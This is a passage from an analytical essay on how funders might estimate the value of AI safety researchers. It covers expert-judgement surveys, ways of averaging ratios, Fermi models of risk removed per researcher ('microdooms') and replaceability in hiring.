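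Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement across all confidence levels was 53% before it and 49% after. Among strongly confident researchers, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with about 70 comparisons in each group, the increase could easily be chance.

The recorded discussions suggest why talking might help only sometimes. A language model attributed 37% of disagreements to somebody misreading or misunderstanding a proposal, not knowing of earlier work, or being unsure how far the proposal had to answer the question. A conversation can fix most of those problems. The model attributed another 44% to different expectations about how AI systems will behave, or to different views on how much importance, novelty and tractability should count. Well-informed people can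 still disagree about those after an hour of discussion.

### Ranking people by their ideas

Many interviews for research jobs include a discussion of what the candidate would like to work on. The TASTE data give some idea of how much one interviewer's opinion of the answer is worth. If two judges' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, they agree about which of two random proposals is better with probability

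1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Agreement of 53% corresponds to an r of only 0.09. With 370 comparisons the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 0.25. At 0.09, a single judge's scores have a correlation of 0.31 with the average opinion of a very large panel. For a panel of k judges the correlation is

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r))

which is 0.54 for four judges and 0.71 for ten. If a funder picked the best of 20 proposals on one judge's score, there would be about a 27% chance that the large panel would place it in the bottom half.

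Real candidates are probably easier to tell apart than these proposals. The same AI model wrote all the proposals and earlier filters had removed the weak ones, so they were more alike than the ideas of 20 different people would be. An interviewer can also hear several ideas from each person. Still, much of a ranking based on each researcher's one conversation with one senior colleague is likely to be noise.

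A larger panel averages out the noise but not any mistake that its members share. Suppose a large panel's opinion correlates at 0.7 with how valuable a proposal would really be. One judge's score would then correlate at about 0.2 with real value, and the average of ten judges' scores at 0.5. Adding more judges could not raise the correlation above 0.7.

The design of TASTE may also have favoured conventional ideas. Judges were told to focus on areas where they could form preferences that an experienced researcher in the field "would agree with". When Baig and colleagues chose among the model's proposals, they treated similarity to existing proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute as a sign of quality. This was reasonable for their purpose, but the judges might never have seen a strange proposal that would have turned out to matter, or might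 have marked it down if they had.

Finding out whether the proposals judges prefer are better requires carrying out some that they prefer and some that they don't. A fellowship could do this cheaply by giving fellows a few projects that the judges disliked along with those they liked, then having different judges assess the results without knowing which projects the first judges had liked.

### How the question changes the answer

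The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, describes an earlier survey by the Institute on the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with odds of one in some number, and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

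Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the Institute's more recent survey, replied that this has more to do with the difficulty of expressing very low probabilities than with wording in general. He has a point, and the examples may have mattered as much as the odds. People comparing two researchers don't have to choose between one in 20 and one in 15 million. But a question about multiples has a milder form of the same weakness, because it has no natural upper limit. People who see 2, 5 and 10 as examples will presumably give lower answers than people who see 10, 100 and 1,000.

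Something like this may have happened in the surveys of employers. The median value of a senior hire tripled between 2017 and 2018. The wording had changed slightly, and 80,000 Hours warned that people might have been influenced by reading the previous year's results.

### Who answers

Small panels make these problems worse. In a pilot that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten generalists with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance of several extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The specialists' median was above 18% for every event and the generalists' was below 0.5%. METR calls some of the combined figures fragile because individual estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Replacing a few specialists with generalists, or the reverse, would change the combined figures more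 than new evidence could.

If experts differ about a multiple as much as employers differed about hires in 2018, it would take about 20 judges with independent errors to estimate the typical answer to within a factor of 2. If a third of the variance in their errors is shared, their combined estimate could still be off by a factor of almost 6, however many judges there are.

People favour the kind of work they do, which is a likely source of shared error. In 2018, the main group of leaders rated donations to a fund for animal welfare at a tenth of the value of donations to a fund for building the effective altruism community. 80,000 Hours put the same question to 13 people at organisations working on animal welfare or global poverty, and their median answer was 1.33 times the value. Some of this 13-fold difference surely arises because people choose to work on what they already believe is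 most valuable. Whatever the cause, a panel drawn mostly from interpretability will probably undervalue theorists, and vice versa.

The field has only 600 to 1,200 people, so judges who know enough to assess a researcher have often worked with them, and friendship is hard to avoid. Employers who estimate the value of their own hires have a similar conflict of interest, since a high figure reflects well on their judgement. 80,000 Hours point out that employers could also have a reason to give low figures, because an organisation that says it values people far above money may discourage donors.

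Reputation is a subtler problem. TASTE's judges scored anonymous proposals written by a machine, and at first they hardly agreed. If a panel agrees strongly about which named researchers are best, some of that agreement must come from things other than the promise of their next ideas. It could come from the researchers' track records, which are useful evidence. But judges could also favour someone because they've heard that the others do, and then ten favourable opinions may be worth only one or two independent ones.

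### Combining answers of 2, 5 and 100

Suppose we ask three judges how many median researchers it would take to match a certain top researcher, and they answer 2, 5 and 100. The arithmetic mean of their answers is about 36, the geometric mean (the cube root of 2 × 5 × 100) is 10, and the median is 5. A funder who could hire either the top researcher or eight median ones for the same money should choose the top researcher if they use either mean, but the eight if they use the median.

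| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 2, 5 and 100 | 36 | 10 | 5 |
| Third judge says 1,000 instead | 336 | 22 | 5 |
| Question asked the other way round | 4.2 | 10 | 5 |

For the last row, the judges say what fraction of the top researcher a median one is worth. Their answers are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. The arithmetic mean is 0.237, which makes the top researcher worth 4.2 median ones. The same opinions give 36 or 4.2, depending only on which way the question is asked. The geometric mean and the median don't have this problem.

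The geometric mean is a good choice when judges are all estimating the same ratio and are as likely to overestimate it by a given factor as to underestimate it by the same factor. The median is safer when some answers may be blunders. In the 2017 survey of employers, a single answer raised the mean value of a senior hire from $3.6 million to $7.6 million. Since there were 24 answers, that one must have been about $100 million. The median was $1 million, and that answer had little effect on it.

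There is still a case for the arithmetic mean. Moss and Sleegers prefer it because they want the total value of all hires, and a few very valuable people contribute much of that total. If a funder thinks each of the three judges is equally likely to be right, the top researcher's expected achievement is 36 times a median researcher's. But 93% of that figure comes from the third judge, so before spending money based on it, the funder should ask that judge for their reasons and consider whether the answer still seems right.

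The funder can learn very little from three answers this far apart, whichever average it chooses. If the logarithms of judges' answers follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean runs from 0.06 to about 1,600. Listing the three answers would be more honest than reporting only an average.

### A protocol

A funder who wants to compare several researchers could proceed as follows.

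1. Define the comparison in writing. For example: the value for reducing catastrophic risk of the work each person would do in the next three years, in the same job and with the same budget.
2. Recruit about 20 judges from different organisations and research approaches. Nobody should rate themselves, a friend, a rival or a recent collaborator.
3. Pick three or more pieces of work at random from each researcher's recent record, and remove the names where possible. Choosing only the best work would hide how good the rest is. Add a few well-known older works that every judge rates, so that their scales can be compared.
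4. Ask for ratios. Put half of the questions the other way round, include extra pairs to check consistency, and repeat a few after two weeks.
5. Have the judges answer privately, with a range and a level of confidence, before they discuss anything. Then let them discuss the largest disagreements in small groups and revise their answers privately. TASTE used a version of this procedure, which resembles an established method called IDEA.
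6. Fit a scale to each judge's answers using logarithms, and take the median across judges. Report the geometric mean and the full spread beside it, both before and after discussion.
7. Move the results towards the median researcher to allow for error. If the panel's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with real value on a logarithmic scale, an apparent multiple of 9 should become 3.
8. Keep the answers, and compare them with what the researchers have achieved three years later.

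The scores from step 6 describe the average value of a person's work, so the funder still has to multiply them by how much work each person produces. TASTE's researchers each spent about two and a half hours on every 15 proposals, including discussion. At that rate, 20 judges could each assess three works by each of five researchers in a total of 50 hours, which is little time to spend before making a grant that pays several people for years.

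## Fermi models of the risk one researcher removes

Judges can estimate how many times better one researcher's work is than another's. But a funder choosing between AI safety and another cause also needs to know how much risk each researcher removes, which nobody can measure. People who want a figure use Fermi estimation, which splits a quantity into factors that are easier to guess and multiplies the guesses.

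The simplest version has three factors:

risk removed = total risk × share of it that the field removes × the researcher's share of the field's work

In the earlier illustration, where 600 researchers lower the risk from 10% to 9%, each researcher's equal share of the reduction is about 17 microdooms. The difference one person makes can be tiny even when the total risk is high, as Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*.

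Errors in the factors partly cancel if they are independent. With five factors, each typically off by a factor of 2, the product is typically off by a factor of about 4.7 rather than 32. Multiplying median guesses gives the median of the product, but with log-normal errors of that size, the mean is about 3.3 times higher.

Factors that depend on each other cause more trouble. Suppose someone thinks two possibilities are equally likely: AI poses a 5% risk and research can remove half of it, or AI poses a 50% risk and research can remove 2% of it. The expected reduction is 1.75 percentage points, but multiplying the average risk (27.5%) by the average share removed (26%) gives more than 7 points. This mistake is easy to make because one reason to think the risk is high is that the problem looks hard to solve.

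### Counting research years instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, avoided the hardest factor by estimating only the amount of research done. In 2023 it published models of programmes that draw people into the field, measuring research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average machine learning ability at their most productive. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems can withstand inputs designed to fool them.

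*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* weights each kind of work by the rate at which the Center would trade an hour of it for an hour of another kind. An hour from a professor counts as 10 hours from a research scientist, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student counts as 0.1 hours from a research scientist. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI model, counts 10 times as much as research on adversarial robustness. Some topics count 100 times as much, and others count for nothing.

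Over a career, a person's expected QARYs are

S × A × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) s(t) dt

where S is the weight for the type of job and A is ability relative to the average machine-learning researcher. Inside the integral, which covers 60 years, h is the amount of research labour, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity relative to the person's peak, d the discount for later work and s the chance that the person is still in AI. A programme's benefit is the difference between its participants' QARYs with the programme and without it.

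The Center discounts research by 20% for each year of delay, so d(t) = 0.8^t. It reasons that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, which gives early researchers an outsized influence. If interpretability research had begun a year earlier, for example, it might now have 20% more researchers. At this rate, an endless career that starts today is worth 4.5 years of present work, and one that starts in eight years is worth 0.75 years. Someone who thinks the best safety research has to wait for more advanced models might instead treat research as 20% more valuable with each year of delay, and would then value work done eight years from now about 26 times as highly as the Center does.

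The model's introductory example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and would work on adversarial robustness from year 2 to year 60 after the programme starts. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant. Before discounting, each is expected to produce 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the programme produces 11.6. The 20% annual discount would reduce that to about 0.6.

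One of the real programmes gave stipends to undergraduates who had found safety research to work on. It cost $50,000, and the model's figures imply that it funded about 24 students. Its estimated benefit changed as follows with each set of factors added to the model.

| Factors included | QARYs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Same career for everyone, as in the example | 28 | |
| Chances of reaching each type of job, and the weights for those jobs | 130 | × 4.6 |
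| Ability and relevance of the topic | 900 | × 7 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and the yearly discount | 17 | ÷ 53 |

The final figure is 0.7 QARYs per student, or 340 per million dollars. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme for high-school students with a budget of $9 million, gets 4.7 per million. Most of the inputs were guesses, which the modellers describe as "imputed second-hand following a short moment of thought", and they never managed to discuss the Atlas figures with the fellowship's main organisers.

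Readers had most trouble with the baselines. The model compares each programme with paying a talented scientist $500,000 to study trojans for one year, which yields 84 QARYs, or paying a PhD student $250,000 to do it for five years, which yields 8.7. One reader couldn't see how a single year of work could equal 84. The authors replied that the scientist has ten times average ability and works on a topic with ten times the relevance, which gives 100 QARYs before the discount and slightly less than peak productivity reduce it to 84.

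For the student, the authors multiplied the same 100 in their reply by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for being a student, 5 years, and 0.5 for the discount. They said the result, 12.5, would fall to about 8.4 with more careful numbers. The discount can't explain the fall, because at 20% a year, five years of work are worth 3.0 present years, an average factor of 0.6 rather than 0.5. To get 8.7, the student would have to average 29% of peak productivity, unless some other factor makes up the difference. Another reader searched the published code for the tenfold ability and found every ability variable set to 1.

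The assumption of tenfold ability is also hard to justify as a forecast. If ability is log-normal with σ = 1, about one researcher in 400 is ten times as good as the mean. But if the funder's evidence has a correlation of 0.5 with log ability, only one candidate in 1.7 million would have evidence strong enough to imply an expected ability that high. A candidate at the 99th percentile of that evidence has an expected ability of 2.8 times the mean, which would reduce the scientist's 84 QARYs to about 24. A footnote to the model includes this caveat: ability might vary by several orders of magnitude after the fact, but nobody could be nearly so confident about it beforehand.

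Topic can easily matter more than ability in this framework. Under the Center's weights, an average researcher who studies trojans produces twice as many QARYs as someone five times as able who studies adversarial robustness. The topic weights are also the most contentious inputs, and the authors say a programme's estimated benefit could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views of them.

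### What one more person adds

Turning QARYs into microdooms requires an estimate of how much risk a year of research removes. *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, an early calculator for people considering joining the field, calculates this from three estimates: the total existential risk from AI given all the safety work that people will do, the number of people who will work on safety by the time risky systems arrive, and the share of the bad outcomes that doubling that number would avert.

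Suppose the answers are 10%, 1,000 people and 10%. If every doubling has the same effect, adding one person to N people is 1/(N ln 2) of a doubling, so the newcomer removes

0.1 × 0.1 / (1,000 × 0.69)

or about 14 microdooms. A reader remarked that the tool had replaced one confusing question with two. One of the authors answered that the new questions were still hard, but that it was much easier to have a sense of the reasonable range. Another reader thought that people who join early should count for more than those who join at the end. The authors agreed that this was missing, but guessed that it would change the answer by less than a factor of ten, because a person who joins now probably makes the field larger in later years too.

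A set of three simple models on the Effective Altruism Forum works in microdooms directly. Their author calls them extremely naive and assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%. The model with diminishing returns can be written as

R(N) = A × ln N / ln N*

Here R is the risk that N people remove, and A is the risk removed when the field is at its ideal size, N*. The author sets A at 20 percentage points, N* at 100,000 and N at 350. One more person then removes about A/(N ln N*), or just under 50 microdooms. The published figure is 49.

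Because the model is logarithmic, half of the 20 points come from the first 316 people (316 is the square root of 100,000), and the other 99,684 people provide the rest. With these inputs, each doubling of the field removes 1.2 points, whether from 10 people to 20 or from 50,000 to 100,000.

The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the field. One more researcher removes 29 microdooms in a field of 600, 14 in a field of 1,200, and only about 7 in a field of 2,500. A field of 600 that grew by 21% a year would reach 2,500 in seven and a half years. If the estimate should use the field's size when dangerous systems arrive, as in the older calculator, then 7 is a better figure than 50 for someone starting out.

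The ideal size matters much less. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the result for a field of 350 from 50 microdooms to 35. The shape of the curve makes a bigger difference. If the risk removed grew with the square root of the number of people, and 100,000 people still removed 20 points, the 351st person would remove about 17 microdooms. If it grew in a straight line, they would remove 2. The logarithm implies the largest effect for a newcomer, even though it has the strongest diminishing returns, because all three curves have to reach the same 20 points and only the logarithm is still steep at 350 people and nearly flat by 100,000.

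The author's own linear model assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would remove 10 percentage points of risk, or about 10 microdooms per person. As the author concludes, all the models give at least one microdoom per additional professional, but mainly because they all assume that research can remove 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. If 100,000 people could remove only one point, the logarithmic model would give 0.35 microdooms for a newcomer to a field of 2,500.

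### When an average stands in for the margin

In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people remove 10.2 percentage points of risk, an average of 291 microdooms each, while one more person removes 50. In a field of N people, the average is exactly ln N times what one more person removes. That ratio is 5.9 for a field of 350, 6.4 for 600 and 7.8 for 2,500.

More generally, the marginal contribution as a fraction of the average is

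(N / R) × dR/dN

The ratio of the marginal researcher's benefit to the average researcher's is 1 if returns are constant, 0.5 if the risk removed grows with the square root of headcount, and 1/ln N in the logarithmic model, where N is headcount. An analyst who estimates the marginal benefit by dividing the field's total benefit by its headcount implicitly assumes constant returns.

In a career-impact calculator from 2022, the alignment community had a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work might matter. The calculator divided this chance by the expected number of people in the field to estimate one person's share. A reader objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have, and suggested assuming that each doubling of cumulative effort lowers the risk by a fixed proportion, perhaps 5 to 10%.

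The calculator's author agreed and added a correction. The correction assumes that each additional person contributes less than the last by a constant proportion, which it calculates from the user's estimate of how much half the community would achieve. If half the community would achieve 70% as much as the whole, for instance, the newest member adds about 38% of the average member's contribution.

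Another commenter thought the objection was nitpicking, because nobody knows the real curve and it could have stretches where returns increase. They said a brilliant researcher might get nowhere alone but succeed with a whole organisation around them. That is a fair criticism of any particular formula, and a small group that lacks one essential skill may well gain more from its next member than from its average one. But it doesn't justify using the average, because the average is correct only if the real curve has constant returns.

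### A Pareto field of 350

The third microdoom model divides the risk that today's researchers remove among them. It assumes that 350 people together remove 10 percentage points of risk, and that their impact has a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. The median person then removes 31 microdooms and the person at the 90th percentile removes 269, while the mean is 286.

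These percentiles imply a Pareto exponent. The 90th percentile of a Pareto distribution is 5^(1/α) times the median, and 269/31 is 8.7, so

α = ln 5 / ln 8.7 ≈ 0.75

The other published percentiles give nearly the same answer. A Pareto distribution with an exponent below 1 and no upper limit has no finite mean, because ever rarer and larger values keep adding to it. The published mean of 286 microdooms is instead the field's total of 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. If those people are at evenly spaced points on the curve, the best of them removes about 32,000 microdooms, roughly a third of the field's total.

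The rule that 10% do 90% gives a different exponent if the population is unlimited. The top tenth's share is 0.1^(1 − 1/α), which equals 0.9 when α is about 1.05. But in a group of only 350 people with that exponent, the top tenth would typically hold about 60% of the total, because the group probably doesn't include the extremely rare people who account for most of the difference. A group that small needs a lower exponent to get close to 90%, which is probably how the published percentiles arose, though even they give the top tenth only about 85%.

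The table divides the same 10 points among 350 people in three ways, in microdooms.

| | Published model, α ≈ 0.75 | Unlimited Pareto, α ≈ 1.05 | Log-normal, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 31 | 25 | 173 |
| 90th percentile | 269 | 118 | 624 |
| 99th percentile | 5,900 | 1,060 | 1,770 |
| Mean | 286 | 286 | 286 |
| 99th percentile ÷ median | 190 | 42 | 10 |

A multiple of 190 is far larger than any in the evidence on scientists, where the corresponding figure was 7.5 for physicists' career citations and 16 for citations to *Nature* papers. The assumption also greatly lowers the estimate for the typical researcher. With the log-normal, and the same total for the field, the median researcher removes more than five times as much risk as in the published model.

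The Pareto percentiles stay the same whatever the field's ideal size. One reader thought this must be wrong, but it follows from the model, which divides up a reduction that the field has already achieved. The model doesn't describe what happens when somebody joins or leaves, but combining it with the logarithmic model gives an estimate. The median person does about a ninth of an average person's work, so one more of them would remove about 5 microdooms, compared with a share of 31 in the Pareto model. If the star who does a third of the work left, the field would lose about 6,700 microdooms, compared with the star's Pareto share of 32,000.

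### Bringing the solution forward

Headcount models leave out timing. *The impact you might have working on AI safety* describes a calculator that models a race between artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and an alignment solution cheap enough for everybody to use. The calculator assumes that AGI kills everyone with probability p if it arrives first, and that everyone survives if the solution arrives first.

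The user enters a probability distribution for each date. A researcher makes alignment progress go slightly faster during their career, which brings the solution forward, and saves the world if AGI would have arrived in the gap between the new date and the old one. For a small change, the risk removed is approximately

p × δ × ∫ f(t) g(t) dt

where δ is how many years sooner the solution comes, and f and g are the probability densities of the two dates. The integral measures how close the race is.

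Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, there is a 50% chance that the solution would come in the second half of that period, and p is 20%. Somebody who speeds up the field by one part in 600 for the next ten years brings the solution forward by six days. That removes

0.2 × (10/600) × 0.05 × 0.5

or about 83 microdooms. But one person in a field of 600 speeds it up by one part in 600 only if returns are constant. If progress grows with the square root of headcount, the answer is 42, so the mistake of using an average can enter here as well.

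The calculator offers a way to estimate the speed-up in two steps: how much of the field's progress comes from the person's organisation, and how much faster the person makes that organisation. If an organisation provides 5% of the progress and a researcher makes the organisation 2% faster, the whole field goes 0.1% faster.

In this model, the same person can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on when AGI and the solution would arrive. If AGI will certainly arrive within ten years and the solution is at least twenty years away, six days make no difference. The logarithmic model would give 50 microdooms whatever the dates. The race model has a weakness too, because it assigns no value to work that makes AGI somewhat safer without solving the whole problem.

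The calculator's author calls its assumptions very strong and wrong, and doesn't know whether more realistic ones would raise or lower the results. For example, it treats the two dates as independent, although better AI presumably helps with alignment research. It also treats the researcher's speed-up as known. According to the author, this hardly matters if the speed-up is small but could make the estimate completely wrong in more extreme cases. A researcher who might transform the field is one of those cases.

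### Two estimates from April 2026

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), by a first-year university student, tries to find a lower limit for a new graduate's impact. It starts with a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of research effort lowers that by 5%. The graduate works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives but, as a beginner, contributes the equivalent of only 1.7 average researcher-years to a total of about 15,000. It then counts only 30% of the result, because somebody else might have done the job.

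The result is equivalent to giving $13.6 million to charities that save a life for $4,000, which would save 3,400 lives. The calculator counts about 90 billion people as at stake, including future generations, so saving 3,400 lives corresponds to reducing the risk by 0.038 microdooms.

The published result doesn't quite follow from the inputs. Adding 1.7 researcher-years to 15,000 is about 0.00017 of a doubling, which gives 0.019 microdooms, half the published figure. You would get the published figure if cumulative research doubled about three times and the graduate received a proportional share of the total benefit. The calculator therefore seems to use an average. But its 5% comes from a reader's 2022 proposal to assume a fixed reduction per doubling, which was meant to avoid using an average.

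The starting risk contained a much larger error. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, but one of its members pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%. The student corrected the error in May 2026 but couldn't say where 0.75% came from. The student now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. Changing only the starting risk to 25% gives 1.3 microdooms. The lowest figure the post cites is 0.38%, from forecasters in a tournament whose results came out in 2023, so the choice of forecasters alone can change the answer 66-fold.

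The post's data on how much researchers differ come from a study of Norwegian universities published in 1989. The most prolific 20% of academics produced half of the output, and the least prolific half produced about 15%. If output is log-normal, the first figure implies a σ of 0.84 and the second a σ of 1.04, which supports the value of about 1 used in many of the illustrations here. The student uses the same data to rate a beginner at 0.3 times the average researcher. On that scale, someone at the 99th percentile of a log-normal field with σ = 1 would rate about 6.2 times the average.

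Another estimate from the same month divides the field's total benefit by the number of researchers. In the cautious version, 10,000 researchers work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1%, or 0.01 microdooms per researcher. In the central version, 2,500 researchers work for five years and have a 50% chance of lowering it by 5%, or 10 microdooms per researcher. Its author concludes that saving one life takes a year of work under the cautious assumptions and about five minutes under the central ones.

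The calculation treats those reductions as percentage points. If they are meant as proportions of the risk, and the risk is 10%, both results should be ten times lower. And if returns are logarithmic, the central figure of 10 becomes 1.3 for one more researcher.

### The estimates side by side

The figures marked "example" use the illustrative inputs given above.

| Estimate | Main inputs | Type of figure | Microdooms per person |
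|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic model | 20 points removed by 100,000 people, 350 now | marginal | 50 |
| Logarithmic model, larger field | the same, with 2,500 now | marginal | 7 |
| Linear model | 10 points removed by growth from 350 to 10,000 | marginal | 10 |
| Pareto model, mean | 10 points removed by 350 people | average | 286 |
| Pareto model, median | the same | share of total | 31 |
| *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, example | 10% risk, 10% of it averted per doubling, 1,000 people | marginal | 14 |
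| *The impact you might have working on AI safety*, example | solution six days sooner, 20% chance that unaligned AGI is fatal | marginal if returns are constant | 83 |
| *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, as published | 0.75% risk, 5% of it averted per doubling | average | 0.04 |
| The same, with Samotsvety's figure | 25% risk | average | 1.3 |
| Other April 2026 estimate, cautious | 0.01 points removed by 10,000 people | average | 0.01 |
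| Other April 2026 estimate, central | 2.5 points removed by 2,500 people | average | 10 |

The highest figure is almost 30,000 times the lowest, but some of the models agree more closely than the table suggests. If the risk is 25%, doubling the amount of research removes 1.25 percentage points of risk in the student's calculator and 1.2 in the logarithmic model. Their results still differ by a factor of about 40 because the calculator, unlike the logarithmic model, assumes a short career and a larger total amount of research, and includes a reduction for replaceability.

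The number of points removed per doubling is the input most worth improving, and nobody has measured it. The student acknowledges this and invites better figures. The agreement between the estimates of 1.2 and 1.25 doesn't replace a measurement, because one follows from a guess about what 100,000 people could achieve and the other from a range that a commenter suggested.

Even with a common unit, two people can agree about what a piece of work does and disagree about how many microdooms it removes, because they expect the danger to last for different lengths of time. Suppose the work lowers this year's risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9% and leaves the risk in each later year at 1%. If the danger lasts ten years in all, the work removes about 910 microdooms from the total risk. If the danger lasts a thousand years, the work removes about 0.04, because a catastrophe would almost certainly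 happen later anyway.

A funder who only wants to compare a top researcher with a median one can ignore most of these disputes. If both would work in the same field over the same years, the total risk, the reduction per doubling and the size of the field multiply both results equally and cancel out. This stops being accurate if one person does a large part of the field's work, as in the Pareto model. Otherwise, the two differ only in how much good work they do, how relevant it is and how soon they can start. At the Center for AI Safety's discount rate, a year of research done now counts for almost twice as much as one done three years later.

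## What would have happened without the researcher

Those comparisons assume that nobody else would have done the researcher's work, but often another candidate would have taken the job, or another group would have made the same discovery a little later. Allowing for this can make a top researcher's advantage over a median one larger or smaller than the ratio of their outputs.

### The next candidate

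A researcher is replaceable to the extent that someone else would have achieved the same things in their place. When an organisation hires one candidate rather than the runner-up, the total gain is

(H − R) + D − E

H is what the hire achieves in the job, and R is what the runner-up would have achieved in it. D is what the runner-up achieves elsewhere instead, and E is what the hire would otherwise have achieved.

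The direct gain, H − R, depends on how close the runner-up is.

| | Top candidate, distant runner-up | Top candidate, close runner-up | Median candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire's output | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Runner-up's output | 8 | 9.5 | 0.9 |
| Direct gain | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gain ÷ median candidate's gain | 20 | 5 | 1 |

The top candidate produces ten times as much as the median one, but the ratio of their direct gains also depends on how far each leads their runner-up. The median candidate's lead is 10% of their output. If the top candidate's lead is 20% of their output, their direct gain is 20 times the median candidate's. If it is 5%, their direct gain is only 5 times the median candidate's.

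D and E often cancel out. If all these people would do half as much good elsewhere, every gain in the table halves and the ratios stay the same. But if the top candidate could achieve 7 in another job and the distant runner-up only 4, hiring the top candidate gains 10 − 8 + 4 − 7 = −1, so the runner-up should have the job.

The displaced runner-up may also take a post from somebody else, who takes a post from a third person, and so on. If these people are about equally productive in any of the posts, the moves in the middle of the chain don't change the field's total output. The field gains the newcomer and loses whoever fails to find a post at the end. If that last person would have produced 0.5, a newcomer who produces 10 adds 9.5 and a newcomer who produces 1 adds 0.5, so the ratio is 19 however close the runner-up was. A funder who cares about the whole field should therefore compare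 a candidate with the weakest researcher who still has a job, while an employer who cares only about one organisation should compare the candidate with the runner-up.

A displaced person may also leave the field and, as the forum post *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out, serve priorities that the hire doesn't share. A rejected safety researcher might join a team that makes AI systems more powerful. If that work did enough harm to offset 2 units of safety research, it would cancel the whole direct gain from hiring the top candidate over the distant runner-up.

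Economists treat the same problem as one of elasticities, as Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, notes. In a simple labour market, one more person who offers to work raises total employment by

d / (d + s)

of a person, where d and s measure how strongly employers' demand and other workers' supply respond to pay. If employers have a fixed number of posts, d is zero and each newcomer pushes somebody out. If funders will pay for any good candidate who appears, the fraction is close to 1 and almost nobody is displaced.

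### Large hiring rounds

80,000 Hours did much to popularise the idea of replaceability and later regretted how people used it. Its standard example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 lives, because another surgeon would have performed many of them. Early on, it sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact was typically close to zero after this adjustment. It withdrew that suggestion in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) and apologised to anyone the argument had discouraged from taking a job at a high-impact organisation, including 80,000 Hours itself.

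A researcher can still make a difference in a job that someone else would have taken. The employer might not have hired anyone else at the same salary, the researcher might be much better than the next candidate, and the displaced candidate might do good elsewhere. Being replaceable makes a researcher's true impact smaller than it looks, but it's unclear by how much, and half of a large impact is still large. To estimate the difference, 80,000 Hours suggested asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire the researcher.

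How far ahead the top candidate is likely to be depends on how ability is distributed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) used a spreadsheet to simulate rounds of different sizes. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the two best applicants shrinks as more people apply and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. With the log-normal distribution it tried, the gap grows as more people apply, so the best applicant becomes harder to replace.

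As the number of applicants grows, the best applicant's lead over the runner-up increases in absolute terms but shrinks as a share of the best applicant's output. With σ = 1, the lead is typically about twice the median applicant's output with 10 applicants, nearly four times with 100, and more than six times with 1,000. Over the same range, the runner-up's output rises from about 58% of the best applicant's to 70% and then 75%. With more applicants, the employer therefore loses more if the best candidate declines, but a smaller share of that candidate's output is a net gain.

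The absolute gap grows as more people apply only if people differ enough in ability. 80,000 Hours found that it stays constant when σ is 0.4. But the employer ranks candidates on imperfect evidence, so the threshold applies to ρσ, the spread of expected ability, where ρ is the correlation between the evidence and log ability. If σ is 1 and ρ is below 0.4, the employer should expect the gap to shrink as more people apply. The ratings of MATS fellows implied correlations between 0 and 0.48 among people who had already passed selection, so AI safety employers could be on either side of the threshold.

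Imperfect evidence also makes the applicant who looks best easier to replace. With 100 applicants, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the employer should expect the runner-up to produce about 84% as much as the first choice, compared with 70% if the evidence were perfect.

One organisation that was hiring ten people at once told 80,000 Hours that it had many similarly good candidates and found it hard to choose between them. One would expect this even if ability is very unequal, because in the log-normal simulation the gap between the tenth and eleventh candidates is only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. The best of the ten could still be hard to replace. If they withdrew, the eleventh candidate would get an offer, and the organisation would lose the difference between what the two produce. With 100 applicants and σ = 1, the best produces about 3.3 times as much as the tenth, but the best's lead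 over the eleventh is more than 40 times the tenth's lead.

The same holds for a programme like MATS, which selects many people at once. Fellows just above the cut-off are almost completely replaceable, unlike the few best. This difference only helps if the programme can tell the two groups apart.

80,000 Hours lists other reasons real applicants may be more alike than the simulated ones. People who would be bad at a job seldom apply, and people who are too good for it look for something more senior. An organisation that hires faster than its pool of applicants grows will also run out of the best applicants first.

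### Discoveries that would have come later

Even a researcher whose post would otherwise have stayed empty can be replaceable, because other people may be working towards the same result. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that two or more scientists usually make the same discovery independently. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 such discoveries. Two people or groups made 179 of them, three made 51, and more than three made the other 34.

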